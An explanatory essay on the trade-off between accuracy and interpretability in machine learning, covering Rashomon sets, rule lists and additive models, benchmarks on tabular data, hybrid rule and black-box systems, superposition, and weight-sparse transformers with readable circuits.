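A compliance office will seldom treat interpretability as all or nothing. It may prefer a model with two inputs but accept one with five. *The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) scores a model by how someone would explain it step by step, introducing a weighted sum one weight at a time or a tree one split at a time. The simplest score is the number of steps. The most accurate models for each number of steps form a frontier, and the paper calls the accuracy lost in moving along it toward fewer steps the price of interpretability.

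Their toy example predicts a child's age from height and weight, both on a standard scale. The mean squared error is 2.04 with no inputs, 0.42 with the best formula using height alone, and 0.25 with the best formula using both. Dropping weight therefore raises the error by 0.17.

But the best formula, 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight, is harder to explain than its two terms suggest. On its own, the weight term predicts that heavier children are younger, with an error of 4.74, far worse than using no formula at all. The negative sign makes sense only once height is in the formula, much as the vaccination coefficient in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* depended on the other inputs. One could instead start with the best height-only formula and then add weight without changing the height coefficient. Each step then makes sense, but the final error is 0.39, which is 0.14 higher than that of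 the best formula with the same number of terms.

Bertsimas and colleagues found the same with trees that distinguish two species of iris. Two trees each had three splits and misclassified two flowers, but one began with a split that sorted the flowers badly and made sense only after the later ones. Their fuller score adds up the errors of all the intermediate models, multiplying the error at step k by γ to the power k. A large γ makes the score little more than a count of steps, while a small γ makes the early steps matter most and favours models built from many small improvements. The frontier changes shape with γ, so even for one data set, the accuracy lost to interpretability depends on how interpretability is defined, and the DARPA chart's "notional" axis had no such definition.

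### Many good models

Breiman noticed that very different models often predict about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) defines the Rashomon set as all the models whose error on the training data is within a small margin θ of the best model's. If the best model has an error of 20 per cent and θ is 1 percentage point, the set contains every model with an error of 21 per cent or less.

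Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, points out that a trade-off arises only when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one. If it contains even one, the bank can use that model and lose at most θ in accuracy.

Semenova and colleagues argue that a large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. We can picture models as points in space, with similar models close together. Simple models are often scattered so that every complex model has a simple one fairly near it, as a curve with many small wiggles has a smoother curve close by. If the Rashomon set is big enough to contain a whole ball of models around some complex one, and the simple models are scattered densely enough, at least one simple model must fall inside the ball and be nearly as accurate as the best model.

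Noise enlarges the set of models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. Suppose 52 per cent of defendants with a certain record reoffend. A model that predicts they won't is right 48 per cent of the time, only 4 points less often than one that predicts they will. If a simple model differs from the best one only on defendants like these, and they make up a tenth of the total, it is only 0.4 points less accurate overall. On a task without noise, where the best model is always right, a model that differed from it on a tenth of cases would be 10 points less accurate.

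Rudin describes another mechanism, which depends on how the analyst responds to noise. Noise makes results on new data worse, so the analyst restricts training to simpler models, and a larger share of those are about equally good. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) supports the last step. For trees and linear models on 19 data sets, it found that the Rashomon ratio, the share of models in a class that belong to the Rashomon set, fell as the models became more complex.

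A high ratio is weak evidence on its own, because the set is defined relative to the best model in the same class. If every model in a class is equally bad, the ratio is 1. Researchers must therefore also check that the simpler class has not lost accuracy. Semenova and colleagues did this on 52 public data sets, increasing the depth of trees or the degree of polynomials. In all 52, training error at first fell while the ratio stayed level or grew, then the error levelled off while the ratio fell. The turning point was often a good place to stop adding complexity. As a simple test, they suggest running several standard methods. If all of them do about equally well on new cases, the Rashomon set may well be large and a search for an interpretable model worthwhile.

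The argument fails if either of its assumptions is false. Rudin accepts that the Rashomon effect may be weaker on tasks without noise, and she includes images and language among these tasks, because a picture of a chair always contains a chair. I would not include language, since the next word of a text is often uncertain. For example, "She ordered a cup of" can continue with "tea" or "coffee". Large networks still predict the next word far better than any simple model, so the assumption that fails for language is that simple models lie close to the complex ones.

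When engineers train an image network several times from different random starting weights, they get models with similar accuracy that disagree about particular pictures. Image classification therefore also has many good models, but nobody has found a short rule list among them.

### Does the complexity belong to the model or the task?

How much accuracy the office loses under the policy also depends on which models it accepts as readable. Rudin thinks Breiman saw a trade-off partly because the simple models he had in mind were linear formulas and CART trees. She counts as simple any model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, including generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each input. In a linear formula, the risk of reoffending must change by the same amount with every year of age. A curve can fall and then level off, which is closer to what happens, and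 a court can still read it. Adding such models to S lowers its approximation error without making the task any easier.

Parity is an extreme case. The task is to decide whether the number of ones among ten bits is odd. Changing any one bit changes the answer, so a decision tree that tests one bit at a time has to test all ten on every path, and it needs 2^10, or 1,024, leaves. A tree that stops after nine tests is no better than guessing, because each leaf covers two inputs, one odd and one even, and is wrong about one of them. Yet the rule "count the ones and see whether the total is odd" fits on one line, and anybody can apply it.

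Whether parity has a short, readable model thus depends on which operations the model can use. A tree has no counting operation. A points score could count the ones by giving each a point, but it can only compare the total with a threshold, not test whether it is odd. Dziugaite and colleagues allow for this by including written forms of models in their set, so the same function can be interpretable in one form and not in another.

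The second rule in the bank's list is a more ordinary example. It refuses anyone whose debt payments exceed 45 per cent of income. A tree that can only compare debt or income separately with a fixed number would need many splits to approximate this boundary in steps, and would still get some applicants wrong near each step. The rule list avoids those splits because someone divided debt payments by income before training began.

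A richer vocabulary can also make rules accurate but uninformative. If the rules can use the term "applicants the neural network would refuse", a one-line rule list matches the network exactly and explains nothing. A new term helps only if the reader can understand it without understanding the model. "Total" and "debt ratio" pass this test. "Has whiskers" would pass it for photographs, but something must detect the whiskers in the pixels. Some networks recognise such named features first and then predict from them, and how much accuracy they lose depends on the design.

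### Large models of any kind

Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that words make many models look more interpretable than they are. His example is a seemingly transparent diagram of causes and effects, in which the season affects both the sprinkler and the rain, either of these can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The calculations would be identical if random strings replaced "season", "sprinkler" and "rain", or if the same arrows represented the causes of a bad night's sleep. For Wentworth, interpretability means connecting the parts of a model to things in the world. Labelling a part "tree" doesn't make that connection, and checking the label is as hard as checking whether a unit in a neural network responds to trees.

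This is convincing for parts whose meaning comes from training, but less so for inputs. When the bank's rule list mentions a default in the past year, the label refers to a column that the bank fills from credit records, and anyone can compare the two. A commenter on the post also objected that size matters. A network that needs 5,000 unlabelled numbers for a task is plainly less interpretable than a method that needs 5, but if the figures are a quadrillion and a trillion, nobody can read either. The commenter's proposed title, that logical and probabilistic systems can be giant inscrutable messes too, is easier to defend.

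Other critics pointed to large programs that people do understand. The Unity game engine simulates a physical world, Pixar's RenderMan simulates light, and GLEAMviz simulates the spread of epidemics. No single person knows every line of such a program, but its builders divided it into parts with known purposes, so an engineer can find and repair faulty parts. Size alone therefore doesn't make a program opaque. However, people had worked out much of the theory of mechanics, optics and infection before they wrote these programs, so the examples don't cover tasks such as recognising a face.

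In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn made a related argument against the idea that safety researchers should look for a more readable alternative to neural networks. Networks consist largely of matrices, which are grids of numbers. 1a3orn argued that networks are hard to read because of what these grids have learned, and that any model that predicts all human writing as well as GPT-4 did would be hard to read in any format, because it has to represent much of what people write about. As evidence that the grids themselves do not make networks unreadable, 1a3orn cited small networks that researchers had fully decoded, a unit that responded to Pokémon, and an edit that made a language model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

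A theorem by Shane Legg gives this view some support. As Wyeth (2025) summarises it in *Glass box learners want to be black box*, a predictor that can learn every sequence up to a certain complexity must be about that complex itself, where a sequence's complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Wyeth adds that even a short learning algorithm ends up long once what it has learned is included. The theorem only covers predictors that can learn all sequences up to some complexity, so it sets no minimum size for a model of one particular task. Parity shows how short such a model can be. A short program also need not be legible, since one compressed as far as possible looks like random noise.

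Some of the difficulty does come from the networks, which often store several unrelated concepts in the same units. This makes even simple knowledge hard to locate, and a human programmer would avoid it. One reply to 1a3orn made the stronger claim that if researchers can translate a network into a readable program, engineers could in principle have written that program directly. But the loan rule with three lists shows that a readable form can exist and still be impractical to find. Researchers can also convert many networks into decision trees that give exactly the same outputs, but the trees may be astronomically large.

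One can prove that a readable model must be less accurate when the model is a decision tree with a limited number of leaves and the task is parity. Nobody has proved this for photographs or text when the readable model can use a vocabulary as rich as ordinary language. People tried for decades to write rules for these tasks, and neural networks then did far better. That is a good reason to expect that requiring a short, readable model today will reduce accuracy, but it doesn't establish that the loss is permanent.

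## How much accuracy do interpretable models lose on tabular data?

Tables are probably the easiest kind of data for an interpretable model, while photographs and text are the hardest. In tabular data, each row is a case, such as a loan applicant, and each column is a feature people already understand, such as income or the number of late payments. Banks, courts and hospitals keep many of their records in tables, and researchers have measured the trade-off on tables more than on any other kind of data.

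Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, but the claim she defended is narrower. She wrote that when the data are structured and well prepared, and the features are meaningful, complex classifiers such as deep networks and random forests often do no better than much simpler ones such as logistic regression and rule lists. Dividing debt payments by income, as the bank did, is an example of good preparation. Rudin accepted that deep learning had brought major gains in computer vision.

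Rudin also objected that even if DARPA's chart were based on real data, it would be unclear which algorithms it compared. Comparing CART, from 1984, with a deep network from 2018 ignores the work on interpretable models in between. Removing parts of a complex model until it gets worse can also create an artificial trade-off, but this doesn't show how well a model designed to be simple would perform. A fair test needs the best current interpretable models, whose fitting methods differ considerably from CART's.

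### A rule list and a set of curves

CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), which Rudin and colleagues developed, looks for the rule list with the lowest value of

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

Here λ is the accuracy that the user will give up to have one rule fewer. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error on past cases by at least 1 percentage point to earn its place. For defendants in Broward County, Florida, CORELS produced this list:

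1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Trying every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS eliminates large groups of lists. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and misclassifies 33 per cent of defendants, for a score of 0.36. Another list begins with two rules that already misclassify 35 per cent of all defendants. Later rules can't correct those mistakes, because each defendant stops at the first rule that applies. Every list with that beginning therefore scores at least 0.37, so CORELS can skip them all. On the Florida data, it found the best list in under a minute.

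That list is about as accurate as COMPAS on the same defendants, which is unsurprising because a formula with two inputs also did well there. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors. Rudin points out that if people mistype 1 per cent of them, more than half of all forms will contain an error (about 73 per cent, if the errors are independent), so a long questionnaire may be less accurate in use than in a test. However, COMPAS is weak evidence about complex models. Experts designed it without standard machine learning, and Rudin notes that, judging by its documentation, it would be interpretable if its owner published it instead of keeping it secret.

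A rule list gives the same answer to everyone who stops at the same line. An additive model, with its separate curve for each feature, makes finer distinctions. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, gives the general form as

g(y) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ),

where β₀ is a starting value, each f is the curve for one feature, and g turns a probability into log-odds if the outcome is yes or no. Suppose the bank's model starts at −2.0, adds 0.9 for the applicant's debt ratio and 0.5 for her late payments, and subtracts 0.2 because her accounts are old. The total is −0.8, which is a 31 per cent chance of default. If she paid off enough debt to bring the 0.9 down to 0.5, the total would be −1.2 and the chance 23 per cent, just under the bank's limit of 25.

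The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a widely tested additive model, builds a curve for each feature from many small decision trees. Training cycles through the features one at a time for thousands of rounds. At each step, it fits a small tree to the remaining errors and adds a fraction of the tree's output to the current feature's curve. The curves stay separate because each tree uses only one feature. The user can then allow some terms that depend on two features, which are shown as heat maps.

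These pairs sometimes improve accuracy a great deal. In Koike's test on hourly bicycle rentals, linear regression had a typical error of 141.9 rentals, compared with 99.8 for an EBM with single curves and 49.4 for an EBM with pairs. A likely reason is that demand peaks at commuting times on working days but not at weekends, which a single curve for the time of day can't show. But on three yes-or-no tasks in the same test, adding pairs raised the AUC by at most 0.008. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Even with pairs, an EBM can't represent effects that depend on three or more features together, and *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy on data where complicated interactions dominate.

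### How large the gap was

*Trade-Off between Accuracy and Interpretability for Predictive in Silico Modeling* (Johansson, Sönströd and colleagues, 2011) is an early comparison of opaque and transparent methods on 16 biopharmaceutical classification tasks. The opaque methods were generally more accurate, but choosing a transparent one often meant only a limited loss of accuracy.

Researchers at INSEAD and the University of Antwerp tested a wider range of data, with nearly 100 data sets on subjects such as pricing, medical diagnosis and bankruptcy. Their readable models were small sets of rules, small trees and linear models with few terms. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, a readable model could be used without losing accuracy on almost 70 per cent of the data sets. But the journal paper behind the article, *The Non-Linear Nature of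 the Cost of Comprehensibility* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2022), reports a trade-off on 69 per cent of 90 data sets, though the loss was small on most of these and very large on a few. The two accounts are compatible only if the article counts small losses as no loss.

Whether a loss in accuracy looks small depends partly on how it is expressed. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often achieved more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of data sets. Hand measured predictive power as the improvement over always predicting the most common outcome. If that baseline is wrong 30 per cent of the time and the best model 10 per cent, a simple model with 90 per cent of the best model's power is wrong 12 per cent of the time.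 The simple model's accuracy is 2 percentage points lower, but it makes 20 per cent more mistakes.

The choice among readable models can matter as much as the choice between readable and opaque ones. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real data sets. On the 137 where the task was to predict a number, EBM ranked first, followed by a group that included symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. Linear models were near the bottom. On the 79 yes-or-no tasks, EBM had a slight lead and naive Bayes, a simple probability method, did badly, but the researchers found no stable order among the rest. They also could not predict which method would win from a data set's size, noise or other measured properties.

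These results support Rudin's complaint that old methods are used to represent all readable ones, but they don't show that better optimisation makes trees more accurate. Billa and colleagues compared ordinary decision trees with GOSDT, a program that searches for the best small tree. GOSDT's trees had far fewer branches, which made them easier to read, but took roughly a hundred times as long to train. Accuracy was about the same, with a slight advantage for the ordinary trees. The benchmark included no opaque models, so it doesn't measure the accuracy gap between them and either kind of tree.

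Interpretable models for tabular data are usually compared with XGBoost, an opaque model that adds up hundreds of decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes EBM as competitive with XGBoost and random forests, citing a benchmark in the documentation of the software package that provides EBM. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) provide a more independent ranking in *TabArena*. They examined 1,053 data sets from earlier benchmarks, kept 51 that represented real prediction tasks on tables, and ran 16 models on them, testing 200 random settings for most models.

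TabArena rates models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means an expected ten wins for every loss. A random forest with default settings is fixed at 1000. EBM reached 1292 after tuning, so it should beat that forest in about 84 per cent of comparisons. This reverses Breiman's grades, which placed forests above readable models for accuracy. The highest-rated entry had 1569 and should beat EBM about 83 per cent of the time. Elo ratings depend on how often a model wins, not by how much, so this lead could come from many tiny differences. EBM's rating is also for a blend of several fitted EBMs, which is harder to read than a single one.

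### Foundation models for tables

Since then, tabular foundation models, a new type of neural network, have moved to the top of these rankings. A model of this type, such as TabPFN, trains once on a huge number of tables, many of them artificial. The bank then gives it all the past loans with their outcomes, together with the new application, and the network produces a prediction without further training. This makes it more opaque than XGBoost in one respect, because XGBoost produces a set of trees for the bank's data that someone could print, while TabPFN uses the same general-purpose network for every table and produces no separate loan model to inspect.

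Erickson and colleagues found in 2025 that foundation models dominated on small data sets, although the version of TabPFN they used could only take up to 10,000 training cases. By November 2026 the TabArena leaderboard had 109 entries. *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a developer's report on its own foundation models, ranks Seldon fourth with 1904 points, 94 below LimiX-2-1016 and 67 below Kumo-Tabular. These ratings can't be compared with EBM's 1292, because the report sets XGBoost with default settings at 1000, while the 2025 paper set a random forest at 1000.

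*TabTune* (2025), which presents a software library for tabular foundation models, reports that they typically beat XGBoost and similar methods by 2 to 4 percentage points in accuracy. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN averaged 0.854 on 49 classification data sets and XGBoost 0.828, with a plausible range for the difference of 0.010 to 0.047. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compared the newer TabPFN-3 with XGBoost on eight medical data sets, and each was ahead on four. The largest differences were on two collections of intensive-care records, where XGBoost scored 0.792 against TabPFN-3's 0.759 on one and 0.819 against 0.792 on the other.

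If EBM is still roughly level with XGBoost, the best opaque models now lead it by an average of perhaps 2 to 4 points on small and medium-sized tables. That is an inference from separate comparisons, and a direct test of EBM against the newest foundation models would be better evidence. Even so, the lead is probably larger than when Rudin wrote in 2018. On at least some of the data sets where many earlier methods scored about the same, a later method did better with the same columns, so those ties did not mean that the methods had reached the limit set by noise.

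This evidence weakens the practical advice that people often take from Rudin's statement that a trade-off is not necessary, which is to assume that a readable model will be as accurate on tabular data. It doesn't refute the statement itself, since someone may yet find readable models that catch up. Rudin more cautiously proposed that organisations introducing an opaque model for important decisions should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A bank could then see whether an interpretable model would be 3 points less accurate or just as accurate.

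### Whether people can read them

In all these comparisons, a model counts as interpretable because of its form. Koike disputes this for EBM, whose maps for pairs of features often have irregular contours and sudden local jumps that experts can't check against what they know. His alternative, BAM, allows each pair only one smooth hill or valley, and uses 15 pairs in the main test. Its typical error on the bicycle data was 66.0 rentals, compared with 49.4 for EBM with pairs, but it predicted survival on the Titanic about as well as EBM. There is therefore a trade-off among interpretable models too, and a benchmark that uses the most flexible version of EBM may overstate how accurate a model can be while people can still follow it.

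*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) tested how well people understood models from two areas of public policy. The study measured whether users could predict a model's output and identify its most important feature, and how well they thought they understood it. Users understood the opaque models about as well as those researchers usually call interpretable, such as small trees and linear regression, and the study found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. This may be because the simple models were harder to understand than their reputation suggests, or because more information about a model confuses people and makes them do worse on the tasks.

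This is a serious problem for any chart that ranks models by type, but predicting what a model will do is different from following how it does it. A clerk who has watched a network refuse hundreds of applicants with heavy debts may predict its next refusal correctly without knowing that postcode changes one decision in fifty. With a short rule list, she could see that postcode isn't in the rules. The study therefore shows that a readable form doesn't guarantee understanding, but it doesn't settle how much the form helps someone checking for a particular fault.

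### An error that test accuracy hid

The standard example of such a fault comes from medicine. In the 1990s, a team in Pittsburgh trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would develop severe complications, so that the hospital could treat low-risk patients at home. According to the science magazine Nautilus, neural networks were more accurate than the other methods. Another method produced readable rules, one of which implied that patients with asthma were at low risk and should go home, although doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

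The rule correctly described the records. The hospital sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they seldom developed complications. A test on held-out patients couldn't reveal the problem, because those patients had received the same care, so a model scored better if it treated asthma as protective. The error would have appeared only when the hospital acted on the prediction and withheld the treatment that had made it true. Test accuracy measures how well a model predicts outcomes under the old policy, but the hospital needed to predict outcomes under a new one.

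Rich Caruana, who had worked on the networks, argued that they must have learned the same pattern from the same data, but nobody could see it in the weights. The readable rules thus exposed a fault in a more accurate model. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, later fitted an additive model with pairwise interactions to pneumonia records. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest. It too had learned that asthma lowered the risk, but doctors could see the asthma term and remove or correct it without retraining the rest of the model.

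The doctors caught the mistake because it contradicted something they already knew. If the hospital's policy had instead distorted the effect of a blood test whose importance nobody was sure of, the rule would have looked reasonable and might have been used. Readable rules let experts apply their knowledge, so the value of readability depends on how much the experts know.

### Letting rules decide the easy cases

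A bank can use an interpretable model for some applicants and an opaque one for others. Wang and Lin (2019), in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, combined a set of rules with an opaque model. If a case satisfies a rule for "yes" or "no", that rule decides it; otherwise the opaque model does. They call the share of cases that the rules decide the system's transparency, so an opaque model has a transparency of 0 and a complete rule list has a transparency of 1. Measuring accuracy at different levels of transparency gives the actual trade-off between the two for a particular data set, whereas the DARPA chart only sketched a trade-off.

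Hybrid models rely on some cases being easy enough not to need a complex model. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji, 2023) shows why a hybrid might be more accurate than the opaque model alone. If a model can label each of 36 small squares in a grid yes or no, there are 2³⁶ possible models. If the 16 squares in the middle can be replaced by four larger ones without losing accuracy, only 2²⁴ possible models remain, and choosing from a smaller set reduces estimation error. In the paper's experiments, partly transparent hybrids were as accurate as the opaque model, and sometimes more accurate.

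Pan, Wang and Hara (2020), in *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models*, published figures that can be used to calculate a frontier. They trained a list of four rules to work alongside an opaque model that predicts from a survey whether a child will commit an offence. The user chooses how many rules to apply, in order, before handing over to the opaque model. The last column shows each rule's share of cases multiplied by its loss of accuracy.

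| Rules in use | Cases decided by rules | Accuracy of the newest rule | Opaque model on the same cases | Total accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.7% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 0 points |
| 2 | 90.3% | 66.0% | 69.7% | 0.2 points |
| 3 | 97.1% | 61.8% | 67.3% | 0.6 points |
| 4 | 99.7% | 52.4% | 71.4% | 1.1 points |

Most of the transparency can be gained without losing accuracy, and nearly half the total loss comes from the last 2.6 per cent of children. But this transparency is less useful than it looks, because the first rule only ever predicts that a child will not offend. If the user stops there, the opaque model makes every prediction that a child will offend, and those are the predictions a family would want to challenge. A bank would have the same problem if its rules approved the obvious applicants and a network decided the rest, because the network would make every refusal.

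The first rule also shows that readers can spot errors in a readable model that they could not see in a neural network's weights. As printed, the rule applies to children whose friends have never broken into a vehicle or building and who have been attacked with a weapon. That can hardly describe 84 per cent of the children in the survey, so the second answer is probably a misprint.

How much accuracy people would give up for a rule depends partly on personal preference. Pan and colleagues showed 154 people, mostly students, pairs of predictions with their estimated accuracies and asked them to choose between the rule and the opaque model. About 80 per cent accepted the rule when it was up to 4 per cent less accurate in relative terms, and at least 30 per cent still did when it was 25 per cent less accurate. The participants had nothing at stake, but Nautilus describes a paying customer that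 also chose rules. An insurance company wanted every percentage point of accuracy it could get, yet when its supplier, an IBM researcher, offered it a neural network and a less accurate set of rules, it took the rules.

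## What does it cost to make a neural network interpretable?

The insurance company could use the rules because they did tolerably well on its tables. On photographs and text, no short rule list is nearly as accurate as a neural network, so an interpretable model requires changing the network or extracting something readable from it. Researchers have tried several ways of doing this since the early 1990s. Each has a different drawback, which isn't always lower accuracy.

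### Three concepts in two neurons

A neuron is a unit in a network that holds one number at a time, computed from weighted inputs. Networks would be much easier to read if each neuron stood for one concept, such as "owns a farm", but a neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, and each concept is spread over several neurons. One likely cause is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied in *Toy Models of Superposition*. In superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, meaning a pattern of values across the neurons, instead of its own neuron.

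Suppose the bank's network has two neurons in which to record three facts about an applicant: she owns a farm, she has recently arrived from abroad, or she guarantees someone else's loan. It can store them as three arrows 120 degrees apart:

- farm: (1, 0)
- arrival: (−0.5, 0.87)
- guarantor: (−0.5, −0.87)

The next layer reads a concept by multiplying the two neurons' values by that concept's pair of numbers, adding the results, and turning any negative total into zero. For a farmer, the neurons hold (1, 0). The total for "farm" is 1, and the other two totals are −0.5, which become zero. The two neurons here give the right reading for all three concepts.

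The readings become inaccurate when more than one fact is true. For a farmer who has just arrived from abroad, the neurons hold (0.5, 0.87), and both concepts are read at half strength. If all three facts are true, the arrows cancel and the neurons hold (0, 0), the same values as when none are true.

How much this matters depends on how rare the concepts are. If each fact is true of 1 per cent of applicants, independently of the others, two or more will be true of about one applicant in 3,400. The network can then use one fewer neuron with almost no loss of accuracy. If each were true of half the applicants, two or more would be true of half the applicants. Most topics are rare in text, so training a network to predict text well also tends to make concepts share neurons.

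Sharing neurons makes the network harder to inspect. A value of −0.5 in the first neuron could mean an arrival or a guarantor, and nothing in the network lists the three directions. A real network has thousands of neurons in each layer and an unknown number of concepts. If designers forbade sharing in this example, they would have to add a third neuron or leave out one of the facts.

Researchers also search for the directions after training, mostly with sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks that approximate a layer's values as a combination of a few directions from a long list. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues object in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) that sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points find different directions. They also cite a test in which randomised sparse autoencoders did as well as trained ones on some standard measures.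 They work for Guide Labs, a company that sells an alternative, but the objection is serious because a list of concepts that changes with the random seed may not be the list the network uses.

### Rules extracted from trained networks

The earliest approach was to derive rules from a trained network without changing it. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, began with rough rules that biologists had written for recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts copying a gene. They turned these rules into a network with a neuron for each conclusion, trained it on examples, and translated the trained network back into rules.

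To translate a neuron into a rule, the algorithm groups incoming weights of similar size, replaces each weight with its group's average, and deletes groups too weak to affect the outcome. Suppose a neuron is left with five inputs, each with a weight of 2, and switches on when the total exceeds 5. Any three inputs are enough, so the rule is "if at least three of these five conditions are true". The extracted rules were almost as accurate as the networks, and more accurate than rules from methods that corrected the biologists' rules directly.

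This worked because each neuron started with a meaning and roughly kept it. The neurons in a network that starts from random weights have no preassigned meanings. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) therefore ignores the network's internals. Its algorithm, TREPAN, generates new cases, runs the network on them, and grows a decision tree that imitates the outputs. A tree grown from real records runs short of data in its lower branches, but TREPAN can generate as many cases as it needs. On four data sets, the trees matched the networks' outputs on roughly 86 to 96 per cent of test cases.

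Disagreements between the network and the tree are a problem whichever model the bank uses to make decisions. If it uses the network to decide and the tree to explain, some applicants get an explanation from a tree that would have decided their case differently. Even where the two agree, the network may have reached its answer in another way. If the bank uses the tree for both, the explanations are faithful, but the bank loses any accuracy advantage the network had. The method also needs named inputs, so it is little help with photographs.

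*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, connects today's work with early attempts to turn small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, into finite-state automata. A finite-state automaton moves between a fixed list of states, so a person can draw it as a diagram. Researchers now mostly look for the mechanism inside the network instead of a readable copy of its behaviour.

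### Setting most of the weights to zero

If the problem is that concepts share neurons, one remedy is to discourage sharing during training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this at OpenAI with small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). A transformer processes text in pieces called tokens and carries information about each token along a set of channels, which every layer reads from and writes to. Normally each neuron connects to every channel. In a weight-sparse transformer, most weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections, and spreading one concept over many neurons uses up those limited connections.

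After each training step, the program keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. It starts with a full network and gradually keeps fewer weights over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. All the models learned to predict the next token in Python code.

To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations, and looked for the smallest part of the network that could do each task, which they call a circuit. The search attaches a switch to every neuron and channel connection, then trains the switches to keep the task error low while leaving as few on as possible. A component that is switched off is fixed at its average value over ordinary code, so it carries no information about the case at hand. The circuit must reach a loss of 0.15, which means it typically gives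 the correct continuation a probability of 86 per cent.

They then did the reverse, removing only the circuit, and performance on the task collapsed. The circuit is therefore both sufficient and necessary for the task, which is much better evidence that the explanation is faithful than a plausible story about what some neurons seem to respond to.

The clearest circuit closes strings. In Python, a piece of text that opens with a double quotation mark must close with a double one, and likewise for single marks. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works as follows:

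1. At the opening quotation mark, two neurons in the first layer respond. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects quotes. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
2. At the point where the string should end, an attention head looks back over the earlier text. An attention head compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier token, then copies a "value" from the tokens that match best.
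3. The quote detector supplies the key, so the head picks out the opening mark, whichever kind it is.
4. The type neuron supplies the value, so the head copies a positive number for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark. This number raises the score of the matching closing mark.

The rule is to find the opening mark and repeat its type. A person can trace this rule in the weights, although nobody wrote it into the network.

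Another circuit, which determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two, gave a tougher test of the researchers' understanding. One attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, and a later one checks whether the average is above a threshold. Extra text dilutes this average. If two open brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, the same two among 200 tokens give 0.01. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close a very long nested list with too few brackets, and it did. An unmatched bracket in a comment before a simple list made the model add too many. Dense models (ordinary ones, without the forced zeros) of similar ability also made errors on the long lists. As with the asthma rule, reading the mechanism exposed an error that an ordinary test set could easily miss.

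The sparse models needed circuits only about a sixteenth the size of those in dense models with the same pretraining loss, meaning both predicted code equally well. But a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, in training and in use, as a dense model of comparable ability. One reason is that AI chips are built to multiply full grids of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the units for this can do about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip can do about 60 trillion. A grid with scattered zeros makes poor use of the fast units.

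The experiments also measured a frontier between pretraining loss and the average number of connections in a circuit. For a network of a given total size, forcing more weights to zero made the circuits smaller and the predictions worse, which is the trade-off in the DARPA chart with real numbers. Enlarging the network while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. The same number of connections can then go in more places, and each neuron has fewer of them. Training on more text also improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

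Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this is far from a usable language model. They have not kept the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they think weight-sparse models are unlikely to ever match the most capable dense ones. They studied three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The four main components of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, while the six channels of the bracket circuit have 283. The bracket circuit would probably be difficult to find without knowing the task in advance. In harder tasks, some concepts still share neurons. The circuits also fall short of causal scrubbing, a stricter test. It replaces supposedly irrelevant values with values from other texts, whereas this study replaced them with their average.

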